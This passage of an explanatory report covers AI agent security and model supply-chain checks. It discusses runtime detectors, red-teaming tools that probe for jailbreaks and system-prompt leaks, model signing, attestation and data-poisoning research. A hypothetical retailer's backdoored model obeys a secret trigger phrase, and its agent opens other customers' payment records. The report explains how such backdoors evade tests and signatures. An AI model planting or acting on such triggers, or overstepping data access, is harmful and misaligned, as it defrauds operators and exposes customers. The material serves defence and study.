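Suppose a detector raises 200 false alarms a day and an analyst needs ten minutes to dismiss each one. That is about 33 hours of work every day, or more than four full-time people. If 20 of the day's sessions are real attacks and the detector catches two-thirds of them, the analysts would find about 13 attacks among some 213 alerts, or roughly one in 16.

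Uber's actual alerts were better than that. Its analysts judged that 34% were real problems, mostly exposed credentials, and another 17% were suspicious but harmless, usually because Uber's own security testers had caused them. The other 49% were false alarms, many from long sessions on large codebases. These percentages are shares of alerts, not sessions, so they don't show whether 0.1% is too high or too low.

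An hourly check can also come too late. ADR found hundreds of credentials that staff had accidentally sent outside the company, but often the damage was already done. Uber therefore added a filter that uses hooks, points at which an agent's program pauses and lets another program allow, change or block what comes next. The filter searches each prompt for text that looks like a password or key before the prompt leaves the laptop. Of the 212 distinct strings it flagged, 206 were real credentials. Few of its flags were false, but the figure doesn't show how many credentials it missed. Pattern matching works here because keys have recognisable formats, but Li and colleagues found that it fails when the task requires understanding what a tool does.

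### Numbat's fixed rules

Numbat, which the AI search company Perplexity released in late July 2026, has a similar purpose. According to Open Source For You, it converts saved sessions, live hooks and log streams from different agents into a single format, so one rule can cover products from several suppliers. The blog post *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) describes Numbat as aimed more at trusted agents that exceed their authority than at outside attackers.

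In *numbat*, McRee (2026) describes trying the Numbat tool on his own computer. Its first command listed more installed AI agents than he expected. He then asked Claude Code to scan a network with nmap, a common tool for finding machines and open services. A built-in rule matched the command, and Numbat wrote the finding to a file. Numbat can also gather an investigation's evidence in a case folder, with a checksum for each file.

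Numbat only records by default. To block an action, an administrator has to copy the relevant rule, switch on enforcement and install it again. A company could therefore install Numbat everywhere and still block nothing, so a buyer would want to ask whether enforcement is switched on.

A fixed rule is quick and predictable, takes little compute, and can be read by an auditor, but it is easy to avoid. The network-scan rule matches only when the agent runs a known scanning program with particular options. If an agent wrote its own few lines of code to do the same scan, that rule would not match, though another might. ADR's second model could in principle recognise the purpose of the code, but its verdicts are harder to predict and can change when the model changes. McRee's test, a demonstration by one enthusiastic user, shows that one rule works on the behaviour it describes. He did not measure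 how many harmful actions the rules miss.

### Restricting the agent

NVIDIA's OpenShell is a runtime, a layer of software that an agent runs inside. NVIDIA says it restricts what the agent can "see, touch and do". The retailer could use such a layer to give its agent access to only the order and payment databases. That would limit the harm if someone took over the agent, but it would not by itself stop fault (c), because the agent needs the payment database to do its job.

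The retailer needs a narrower rule that lets the agent read a payment record only if it belongs to the customer in the current conversation. Amazon's Cedar, a language for writing permissions, is meant for such rules. A program would then apply the rule the same way every time, whatever the model wrote. Someone still has to write the rule, and the harness has to pass the correct customer's identity to the permission system.

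NVIDIA's NOOA framework is a way of organising an agent's code, although it too can look like a restriction. According to Campus Technology, it represents an agent as a Python class, a standard unit of code. The class's methods are the things the agent can do, its fields hold what the agent remembers, and the descriptions in the code serve as prompts. Type annotations state what kind of data a method accepts, which sets out what each call must look like. Programmers can test and review the agent with their ordinary tools.

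This makes the agent's behaviour easier to follow, but NVIDIA warns that NOOA is "not a containment boundary". A method that requires a customer number and a refund amount, and rejects anything else, would still accept the wrong customer's number. If the agent can run code, the class structure does not stop that code from opening other files on the machine, so a layer such as OpenShell has to block that access.

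### Attacking a running copy

Some software flaws are hard to see in the source code and obvious when the program runs. Chainguard, the company behind the Athena coalition, sells a service that looks for them. Help Net Security's *Chainguard Harness uses frontier AI to test running applications for vulnerabilities* describes the process:

1. Chainguard Harness takes the customer's source code and builds the application as it would ship.
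2. It starts the application in a microVM, a small virtual machine with no outgoing network connection and no credentials inside.
3. An advanced AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, attacks the running copy.
4. The harness replays each successful attack in a fresh virtual machine, and keeps the finding only if the attack works every time.
5. A Chainguard engineer reviews the report and a proposed fix before the customer receives them.

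If the flaw is in an open-source component, Chainguard reports it to the maintainers through Athena.

Replaying is a strong check against false alarms, but the harness may discard real flaws that appear only sometimes, for example when two requests arrive at almost the same moment. The same rule would work poorly for a language model, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt and may fail on only one attempt in twenty.

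Chainguard has not shown how many flaws the harness misses. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said the harness had found serious vulnerabilities every time the company used it. That is plausible, given how many flaws other AI tools have found this year, but he is selling the service and gave no figures.

The isolated copy also differs from the system in service. If the retailer submitted its application, the harness might find fault (b), the unknown flaw in the inference server, as long as the copy included that server. It would not find fault (c), because the copy would have no working key to the payment database. Leaving out the credentials is the right choice when an AI model is attacking the system, but a clean report then covers only the software, not the permissions around it.

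### Probing the model

Other tools test the model's replies. NVIDIA describes its open-source scanner garak as a way to check a model before release for data leaks, prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions).

A garak scan has two main parts. A probe sends the model prompts meant to provoke one type of failure, and a detector checks each reply for signs of that failure. For example, a probe might ask the retailer's model in 50 different ways to reveal its confidential instructions. The detector could then search the replies for a distinctive sentence from those instructions.

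Both the probe and the detector can miss a failure. The probe may not include the wording that would have made the model reveal its instructions. Or the model might reveal them in French, and a detector that looks for the English sentence would count the reply as safe. A report of "no failures" therefore means only that the detector recognised none in the replies to these prompts. Anyone who relies on the report needs to know which probes and detectors the tester used.

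Microsoft's PyRIT automates red teaming, in which people attack their own system to find its weaknesses. It keeps a record of its work and can send attacks to common AI services or to an address the user chooses. The custom address matters for the retailer because its customers never talk to the bare model. If the retailer pointed PyRIT at the whole agent, running on a test copy of its databases, it could learn whether a hostile message leads to a wrong refund as well as a wrong reply.

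RAMPART, also from Microsoft, turns failures found in testing or real incidents into tests that run again whenever the software changes. Once the retailer knew about fault (c), it could write a test in which one customer asks for a refund and the agent must not open anyone else's record. The test would catch the fault if a later update brought it back. Another Microsoft tool, Assert, turns requirements written in ordinary language into tests, so the retailer could in principle have tested the rule before anything went wrong. Both tools depend on someone first thinking of the requirement or experiencing the failure.

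### Model Risk Bench

These tools let each company choose its own tests, which makes the results hard to compare. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a suite of tools meant to give developers a common set of tests. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the suite is available on GitHub and that NVIDIA built it with Microsoft and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance. This collaboration makes it the closest thing to a joint product that the alliance's members have released.

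The suite combines evaluations, shared definitions of risk, and methods of post-training, which is further training to adjust a finished model's behaviour. A developer can test a model, retrain it to correct weaknesses and test it again. The contributors include Cisco, Hugging Face, Reflection, Scale AI, Inflection AI and Hirundo. According to *助力 AI 管控*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Cisco supplied models and tools for securing code, checking tool calls, protecting personal information, tracing a model's origin and keeping content safe. Goodfire is working with NVIDIA on a monitor that looks for signs of harmful intent in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. The monitor is still in development, but it could eventually reveal problems that don't show in the reply.

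Retesting a model after retraining makes sense only if the second test uses new prompts. A model that has trained on the test prompts, or on close copies, can learn to refuse those and little else. The launch coverage in Infosecurity Magazine and IT之家 gives no figures for how much the retraining helps.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis also bases its public leaderboard, the Safety Index, on NVIDIA and Microsoft's list of risks. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) gives examples from each of the five risk areas and shows which ones the index's first version tests.

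| Risk area | In the first version | Planned for later |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive hacking | Malicious tool calls; extraction of a model's safety policy |
| Data protection | Nothing | Disclosure of personal or training data; model theft |
| Content | Self-harm; child safety; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats | Non-consensual sexual imagery |
| Human-AI interaction | Nothing | Deception; manipulative design; sycophancy |
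| Bias | Nothing | Profiling; marginalisation |

Artificial Analysis deliberately started with harms that almost everyone condemns and left out those where the right answer depends on judgement or context. This makes it easier to agree on a score, but the first version therefore omits most of what could go wrong for the retailer, including malicious tool calls and leaks of personal data.

The index sends each model both harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first. The index uses four public evaluations and one of Artificial Analysis' own, which tests whether models still refuse when the user tries common tricks. The score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

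The weight given to refusals can decide which model scores higher. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 97%. If refusals count for two-thirds of an ordinary weighted average, A scores 89.3 and B scores 92.3. If they count for four-fifths, A scores 93.2 and B scores 91.4. A retailer whose customers mostly ask harmless questions would probably prefer B, so it should look at the two rates separately.

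The leaderboard started with 56 models, but its first results don't come from the same test conditions. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include filters outside the model. It runs open-weight models itself, without safety filters. This is realistic, since someone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But a low score for an open-weight model doesn't show how it would perform in a product with filters, and a high score for a closed model may partly reflect its developer's filters.

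### What a clean result means

If a company sends its model 3,000 test prompts and finds no failures, the result sets an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

If the model fails on a proportion *p* of prompts, its chance of passing any one of them is 1 − *p*. The chance that it passes *n* independent prompts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 prompts, this is

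0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

A model that failed once in a thousand prompts would pass the whole test without a failure about 5% of the time, and a worse model would pass less often. The company can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean prompts gives approximately this limit.

| Prompts without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures still possible in 10,000 messages |
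|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

ADR raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks, which by the same arithmetic puts the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at about 1.15%. At 200,000 sessions a day, that would allow 2,300 false alarms, far more than the 200 assumed earlier. The result is good, but the test is too small to show whether analysts could keep up.

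The limit assumes that the prompts are independent and that the detector catches every failure. Testers often produce thousands of prompts by making small changes to a few originals. If 3,000 prompts come from 30 originals, and the model responds the same way to every version of an original, the company has in effect run only 30 tests and the limit is about 10%. If the detector recognises only half of all failures, the limit on the true rate doubles.

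Most importantly, the calculation applies only to prompts like those in the test. A model that passes 3,000 polite questions in English may fail on angry ones or on questions in Portuguese. An attacker also doesn't choose messages at random. If one message in a million causes a failure, the attacker will look for it and send it repeatedly.

### Why a rare trigger escapes

The backdoor in fault (e) is the extreme case. If its trigger phrase is five words long and each word could be any of 10,000 common ones, there are 10,000^5, or 10^20, possible phrases. If each of the 3,000 test prompts contained a different one, the chance of including the right phrase would be about 3 in 10^17. A tester trying a billion phrases a second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all.

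The test result is still correct. The model's failure rate on ordinary messages is below 0.1%, and probably very close to zero, because ordinary customers don't type the phrase. But the person who planted the backdoor knows the phrase and can make the model fail every time. Sending ten times as many ordinary prompts would lower the limit to 0.01% but would not change the attacker's chances.

The search could be much shorter if the attacker picked a phrase that someone could guess, or if the backdoor also responds to near matches, but testers can't count on either.

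### Faults (c) and (e) on the retailer's server

The retailer could catch fault (c) with a simple comparison. For every payment record the agent opens, the harness would log the record's owner and the customer in the conversation, and raise an alert if they differ. This needs no language model and should produce few false alarms, apart from cases such as a customer asking about a present that someone else paid for. The retailer would have to write this check itself, because ADR's sensor reads the logs of coding tools on laptops, and the harness is the retailer's own code. Operating-system monitoring would show only a permitted program connecting to a permitted database. Once the retailer knows about the fault, it can add the narrower permission rule so that the database refuses the request.

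Garak, PyRIT and Model Risk Bench would all miss fault (e) unless one of their prompts happened to contain the trigger. The retailer has a better chance of noticing it in service, because the attacker has to send the phrase to get a refund. If a separate program checks every refund against the company's policy, it will flag the bogus one even if nobody suspects a backdoor. The refund may look like an ordinary model mistake at first, but if the harness has kept the full message, the retailer can send it to a test copy of the agent, reproduce the refund, and remove words one at a time until it finds the phrase responsible. By then the attacker will have received at least one refund, unless the check runs before the payment goes out. If the attacker hasn't sent the phrase yet, the logs will contain no evidence of the backdoor.

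## Signatures, component lists and attestation

The swapped weights file in fault (d) loads normally and contains no hidden code for a scanner to find. To notice the swap, the retailer needs something to compare the file with, such as a signature that the specialist firm made before the swap. Suppliers also produce AI bills of materials, which list what they say went into a model, and operators produce attestations from a processor, which show what software a machine loaded.

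### How to sign a model

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main specification. OMS relies on hash functions such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and an attacker would need about 2^256, or 10^77, attempts to find another file with the same fingerprint.

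1. **Hash every file.** The publisher's program computes a hash of the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads.
2. **List the hashes.** The program writes a manifest. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, each entry gives a file's path and its hash.
3. **Sign the list.** The publisher signs the manifest with a private key. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
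4. **Verify before loading.** The user's program hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed a listed file, verification fails.

A signature check is only as reliable as the user's knowledge of who owns the key. Publishers can sign with certificates from their own company, bare keys or Sigstore, a free signing service that ties a signature to an online account. An attacker could sign an altered model with their own Sigstore account and produce a valid signature. The user's program would reject it only because the verification command also requires the expected signer's name.

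NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains how to verify models from NGC, the company's catalogue of AI software. The user downloads the model, its signature and the public certificate, all from NGC. Someone who took over NGC could in principle replace all three, so a careful user would keep a copy of the certificate from an earlier download or get it from another source.

Hashing takes time because the program has to read every byte. At one gigabyte a second, a 15-gigabyte model takes 15 seconds and a one-terabyte model about 17 minutes. A company running a model on one rented machine can tolerate this delay, but *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that current methods are too slow for checking the largest models at every stage of their use, and proposes hashing on the GPU instead.

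### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed these files and that the files have not changed since. It doesn't prove that the signer trained the model, that the model is safe, or that nobody had stolen the key.

NVIDIA's example of a signed model is a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature lets a user check that the copy is the one NVIDIA published, but it adds no evidence about what Meta did in training. Maruseac and colleagues therefore overstate what OMS does when they write that it lets organisations verify the "trustworthiness" of models as well as their integrity.

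The format can hold more information, and Maruseac and colleagues say that OpenSSF is working with the Coalition for Secure AI to add details such as training data sources and the hardware used. In 2025 this was still a plan. Even if these fields are added, the signature will protect whatever the publisher enters, whether or not it is true.

Adoption has been uneven. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the signing software that April. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is adopting it too. Maruseac and colleagues called OMS "ready for adoption today", yet Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, is still labelled "Alpha", meaning early software.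 Nobody appears to have counted what share of public models are signed.

### When someone converts the model

Many people run a quantized copy of a model rather than the file that the original developer signed. The copy stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Someone other than the developer usually makes the copy, and the conversion changes the weights file, so the developer's signature no longer matches.

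Whoever converts a model can sign the converted copy, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest converter could add a backdoor and still produce a valid signature. To check that the copy is faithful, an outsider has to repeat the conversion from the original weights and see whether the hashes match.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded model repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. None recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion. All of them omitted the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, which can change how a computer rounds numbers. GGUF has no field for this information, so this result partly reflects the format. Only 19 of the description pages stated which release of the conversion software the publisher had used.

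It is possible to reproduce the copies, though. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate two files from each of four repositories that disclosed more than most. After working out the missing settings, they matched seven of the eight files exactly on one common type of processor. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Better records could therefore solve much of the problem. Debian, a version of Linux, shows how much software can be made reproducible, since outsiders can rebuild more than 96% of its packages exactly.

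Even with better records, repeating a conversion cannot reveal a backdoor in the original weights, because a faithful conversion of those weights will match the published copy. Liu and Tsai state that their method cannot detect this attack.

### Signed agent skills

NVIDIA uses the same format to sign its agent skills. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that the signature covers a skill's whole directory, including its scripts and reference documents. This is sensible because an attacker could leave the skill's instructions alone and change a script that those instructions tell the agent to run.

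NVIDIA also distinguishes between knowing who uploaded a file and being able to check the file after download. Many catalogues show the uploader's name, but this doesn't help if someone alters the copy later.

A signature is only one part of what NVIDIA means by a "verified" skill. NVIDIA also evaluates the skill on a set of tasks and scans it for hidden instructions and for behaviour that doesn't match its stated purpose. NVIDIA separates what a skill claims to do, what the automated review found, and whether the user received the same files that NVIDIA reviewed, and the signature covers only the last of these.

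Some skills tell an agent to fetch material from the internet. A refund skill, for example, might tell it to read the latest refund rules from a web page. The skill's signature covers the page's address but not the rules on it, so whoever controls the page can change what the agent does without invalidating the signature.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the software component list to cover models, datasets and training. The two main formats are SPDX, which the Linux Foundation hosts, and CycloneDX. SPDX 3.0 has a field for information about training and can link a model to the datasets it was trained on. CycloneDX puts similar details in a "model card" section, which can list datasets, limitations and ethical considerations.

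The supplier normally provides this information, and a buyer can check only some of it. Suppose the specialist firm gave the retailer this record:

| Field | The firm's entry | Can the retailer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | A 64-character code | Yes, by hashing the file |
| Base model | The name of an open-weight model | Partly, because fine-tuned weights usually stay close to the originals |
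| Training data | "40,000 customer-service conversations" | No, because the firm hasn't published them |
| Limitations | "Not tested in languages other than English" | Partly, by testing the model in other languages |
| Safety assessment | "Passed internal review" | No |

The entries marked "No" in the last column are claims by the supplier. They may well be true, but the format adds no evidence for them. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, likewise criticizes SPDX and CycloneDX for describing a model's history without cryptographic proof. Signing the whole record would show who made the claims and stop anyone from changing them later, but it would not provide evidence for the claim about 40,000 conversations.

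Often there is no claim to check. OWASP, a software security non-profit, has an open-source tool that creates an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) from a model's Hugging Face page and scores its completeness out of 100. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman ran the tool on all 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads.

The tool sorts fields into five categories: required fields; information about the AIBOM and the model's purpose; identity and licence; the model card; and links to outside material such as source code and datasets. The required fields were complete in every record, but they cover only the minimum needed to identify a model in CycloneDX. Erfan and colleagues found that the model-card fields were among the weakest. Limitations, environmental information and meaningful descriptions were often thin or absent.

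These records came from a tool rather than the publishers, so a developer may have documented more in a paper or an internal file that the tool did not read. The study still gives a fair picture of what a buyer can collect automatically. Erfan and colleagues left gaps unfilled because missing entries were part of what they wanted to measure.

The score measures whether fields are filled in, not whether their content is true. An auditor who used it as a criterion could therefore favor a supplier who wrote something false in every field over an honest one who left a few blank.

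### Remote attestation

Signatures and component lists describe files, but a machine may be running different software. Remote attestation gives a remote party evidence of what a machine has loaded. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the processor isolates so that even the cloud provider's staff should not be able to read or alter its contents. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, for example, protect whole virtual machines.

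If the retailer's server ran in such an environment, the process would go like this:

1. **Measure.** As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software that it loads.
2. **Sign.** The processor signs this measurement, together with a one-time number that the checker has just sent, using a key that traces back to the chip maker.
3. **Compare.** A program called the verifier checks that the key belongs to a genuine chip and compares the measurement with the value expected for approved software.
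4. **Decide.** Whoever asked for the check, known as the relying party, uses the verifier's result. The owner of the payment database could refuse to release a key to a server that fails.

Somebody has to supply the expected value, and any update to the measured software changes it. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, keeping up with such changes may be a serious obstacle to adoption. Verifiers also need detailed knowledge of each chip maker's format. *TrustMee* (2026) suggests sending the evidence with a checking program signed by a trusted party. The verifier then needs much less knowledge of the hardware, but it has to trust whoever signed the program.

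The measurement may also leave out the weights. In the example, the inference server loads them from a separate file after the machine has started, so a measurement taken at launch would be the same for the original file and the swapped one. Covering the weights would require the inference server to hash them before loading and include the hash in the signed evidence. The relying party could trust that hash because the attestation had already established which inference server was running.

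Software can also change after launch, so a server with valid evidence from its launch could be compromised an hour later. *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, calls continuous attestation "largely undefined". A draft that MITRE (2026) published in July separates evidence about the platform, the software image and the behaviour of the running system, including the state of the kernel and of individual programs.

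People also have to trust the hardware. Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing’s Inconvenient Truth* (2026), by a writer who supports the technology, says that confidential computing's record of vulnerabilities grows every year and that attestation infrastructure doesn't work at scale. The cloud provider may also run the verifier. An employee of Ritual, a company that builds on this hardware, argues in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that Microsoft's verifier is a black box, so users end up trusting Microsoft's signature instead of checking the hardware's claim themselves. A retailer that chose attestation to avoid relying on its cloud provider should find out who runs the verifier.

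### TRACE

Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE) is a format for combining this kind of evidence about an AI agent in one record. OPAQUE, which sells software for protected computing, started the project and developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would take over governance.

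*TRACE v0.1* includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. The table below lists the record's main parts and the questions each would leave open.

| Part | Contents of the sample | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's identity | Whether it has more access than it needs |
| Model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | How the developer trained it |
| Runtime | Type of processor and measurement of the software | Whether anything changed after the measurement |
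| Policy | Hash of the rules, and a note that the system enforces them | Whether the rules are any good |
| Data class | "Confidential" | Whether someone chose the right label |
| Tool calls | A count of three and a hash of the transcript | What the agent did in those calls |
| Build provenance | The service that built the software, with a security level | Whether the source code had flaws |
| Appraisal | The verifier's address and its positive verdict | Whether the verifier deserves trust |

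The verifier examines the hardware evidence and adds its verdict. Anyone who receives the record can then check the signature without contacting the issuer. The project also runs a public registry that lets people add entries but not remove them, so an operator can't quietly replace a record after an incident. The registry would not by itself reveal a record the operator never submitted.

Outsiders can't verify every field in a TRACE record, although its developers call each one "independently verifiable". They can check that nobody has altered the label "confidential", but not that the data was labelled correctly. The model in the sample is one of Anthropic's closed models, so outsiders have no weights file to hash and compare with the record. Anyone could make that comparison for an open-weight model.

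The hash and count that TRACE records for tool calls reveal almost nothing about what an agent did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that TRACE can prove what agents "actually did", but the record alone doesn't support that claim. The hash is useful if the operator keeps the full transcript, because an auditor can then hash the transcript and confirm that it matches. This check would reveal any edits that the agent had made to its log after the record was signed. In fault (c), the auditor would still have to read the transcript to notice that the agent had opened the wrong customers' payment records.

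OPAQUE (2026) correctly argues that having a model's weights and controlling the machine does not prove that the approved model ran unmodified. This is the best argument for TRACE. Mboizi (2026) adds in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that a TRACE record doesn't prove that a model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. According to the project's documentation, TRACE also doesn't protect the hardware against side-channel attacks, in which someone extracts secrets from physical clues such as timing or power use.

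The developers call the format a preview and warn that future changes may break existing uses. The format works with protected environments from AMD and Intel and with NVIDIA's H100 GPU, so an operator on ordinary rented hardware may be unable to produce a record. The Linux Foundation reported nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this figure doesn't show how many organisations use the format.

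It is also unclear who will do the technical work. The Linux Foundation's announcement and TII (2026) both gave that job to the Coalition for Secure AI, but Infosecurity Magazine later reported that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements. Whoever takes charge will decide which fields are compulsory, and auditors would need to know that before checking records against the format.

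### Proving which program is speaking

The sample TRACE record identifies the agent using SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs cryptographically verifiable names. SPIRE is software that implements the standard. HPE (2026), a computer maker and Open Secure AI Alliance member that contributes to both, describes them as a way to verify agents and services so that only authorised ones can reach a company's systems.

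In the retailer's case, SPIRE would check features of the running program, such as which container image it came from, and issue it a certificate that soon expires. The payment database would require the certificate before answering. This is safer than a permanent password, which a thief could copy and use from another machine for months. The retailer could also see which program made each request.

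Confirming an agent's identity does not establish what it is permitted to do, however. The agent in fault (c) is the retailer's own, so SPIRE would correctly confirm its identity even while it read the wrong customers' records. The retailer would still need the narrower permission rule.

### The swapped file and the signed backdoor

A signature catches fault (d) if the specialist firm signed the model before the swap and the retailer verifies the file each time the server starts. Checking only at download would miss the swap, which happened later, in the retailer's own storage. The attacker could replace the signature file too, but could not sign the swapped model with the firm's key.

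If the firm never signed its model, the retailer can sign the files itself when they arrive. That would reveal any later change, but not one made before the download. If the retailer quantizes the model, it should sign the new file too, because the firm's signature won't match.

An attacker with enough access to the server could turn the check off. Attestation helps if the approved inference server always hashes the weights and the payment database requires this evidence before releasing a key. The swapped model might still load, but without the key it could not issue refunds.

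Fault (e) passes all of these checks. The backdoor was in the weights when the firm signed them, so the signature is valid. The AIBOM can accurately list 40,000 customer-service conversations without recording that a few of them trained the model to obey an odd phrase. A TRACE record would contain the correct hash of the backdoored weights and a positive verdict from the verifier.

The signature becomes useful once somebody discovers the backdoor. Other customers can compare hashes to check whether they have the same file, and the firm will struggle to deny having released it.

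## Verifying how a model was built

The backdoor, fault (e), gets past scans, tests and signatures because they all examine the finished model, which looks normal until someone types the phrase. The alternative is to check how the specialist firm made the model. Suppliers of ordinary software have two good ways to show how they made a program, but neither is easy to apply to a model.

### Provenance and reproducible builds

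Programmers write source code, which other people can read. A build service then turns it into a program, which is much harder to read. If an attacker takes over the build service, they can add malicious code to the program, and reviewing the source won't reveal it.

Build provenance is a record of the source, build service and settings that produced a program, together with the program's hash. OpenSSF has a framework for grading these records, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

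| Level | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the supplier built the package | Mistakes and poor documentation |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

At Level 1, a dishonest supplier can write a false record. At Level 2, the build platform signs the record, so an attacker who later swaps the program can't produce a matching signed record. But even at Level 3, the platform will build malicious source code into a malicious program with a valid provenance record. SLSA therefore covers source code in a separate track.

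Reproducible builds reduce the need to trust the build platform. The developer fixes everything that could vary, such as the compiler version and the time stamps, so that anyone who builds the same source gets exactly the same file. Outsiders build the program on their own machines and compare hashes. If the hashes match, the original build service added nothing to the program. This already works for most of Debian's packages.

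With either method, a reviewer can read the source and have good reason to believe the program came from it. For a model, the source would be the training data, training code, settings and any weights the developer started from, and the build would be the training run.

### Why each step is harder for a model

The first obstacle is that developers often keep the data secret. LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation, criticises "openwashing", where companies present a model as open source but withhold the training data or the fine-tuning scripts. The AI Alliance, another industry group, is less strict. Its *Defining Open Source AI* encourages developers to release datasets, training code and intermediate versions of their models, but describes this as "not strictly required" for using or adapting a model. That is true, but an outsider can't repeat a training run without the data. Some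 developers have good reasons for secrecy. The specialist firm's conversations, for example, probably contain customers' names and addresses.

Repeating a run can also be expensive. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, the small piece of text that a model reads. A model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens, therefore needs about

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10^22 calculations

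If one GPU manages 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, the run takes about 14,000 GPU-hours and costs $35,000. A well-funded auditor could afford that. But the largest models need at least a thousand times as much computation, so repeating one of those runs would cost tens of millions of dollars.

Even a perfect repetition of the training may produce slightly different weights, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the sums. A computer that keeps about seven digits will calculate (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 as 0, because it loses the 1 in the first step. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. GPUs split large sums among thousands of processors, and the order can change between chips or even between runs. Training feeds each result into the next step, so tiny differences grow and the final hashes don't match. An auditor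 can force a fixed order, which usually slows the computation. The alternative is to accept weights that are close but not identical, but an attacker may then be able to hide a change within the tolerance.

Finally, many models are made from other models. The retailer's model went through at least two stages, the original developer's training and the specialist firm's fine-tuning. Developers also merge models, for example by averaging their weights, and the result can inherit problems from any of them. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older one. The new model contains none of the older one's weights, so comparing the two files may not reveal the connection. A complete history would have to cover all of these models.

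### How few bad documents it takes

These gaps would matter less if an attacker had to corrupt a large part of the training data. Researchers had often assumed this was necessary, and measured data poisoning (adding harmful examples to a training set) as a percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage.

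They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Larger models got more data, from about 12 billion tokens for a standard run of the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The backdoor was deliberately simple and made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

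The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model. Training the largest models on more than 20 times as much clean data therefore did not weaken the attack.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the retailer's situation. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data.

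The number 250 may not hold for other backdoors or larger models. It comes from one backdoor that does nothing useful for an attacker, and the study did not pretrain any model with more than 13 billion weights. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. A developer's later training may therefore weaken a backdoor from an earlier stage, but this is not reliable. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. In the retailer's case, fine-tuning was the last stage, so no later training could have weakened the backdoor.

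### The odds of finding one by reading the data

Suppose a developer opens its training data to a reviewer. There are 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and the reviewer reads a random sample of 100,000. The chance that any one document is clean is 1 − 250/100,000,000, or 0.9999975. The chance that all 100,000 are clean is

0.9999975^100,000 ≈ 0.78

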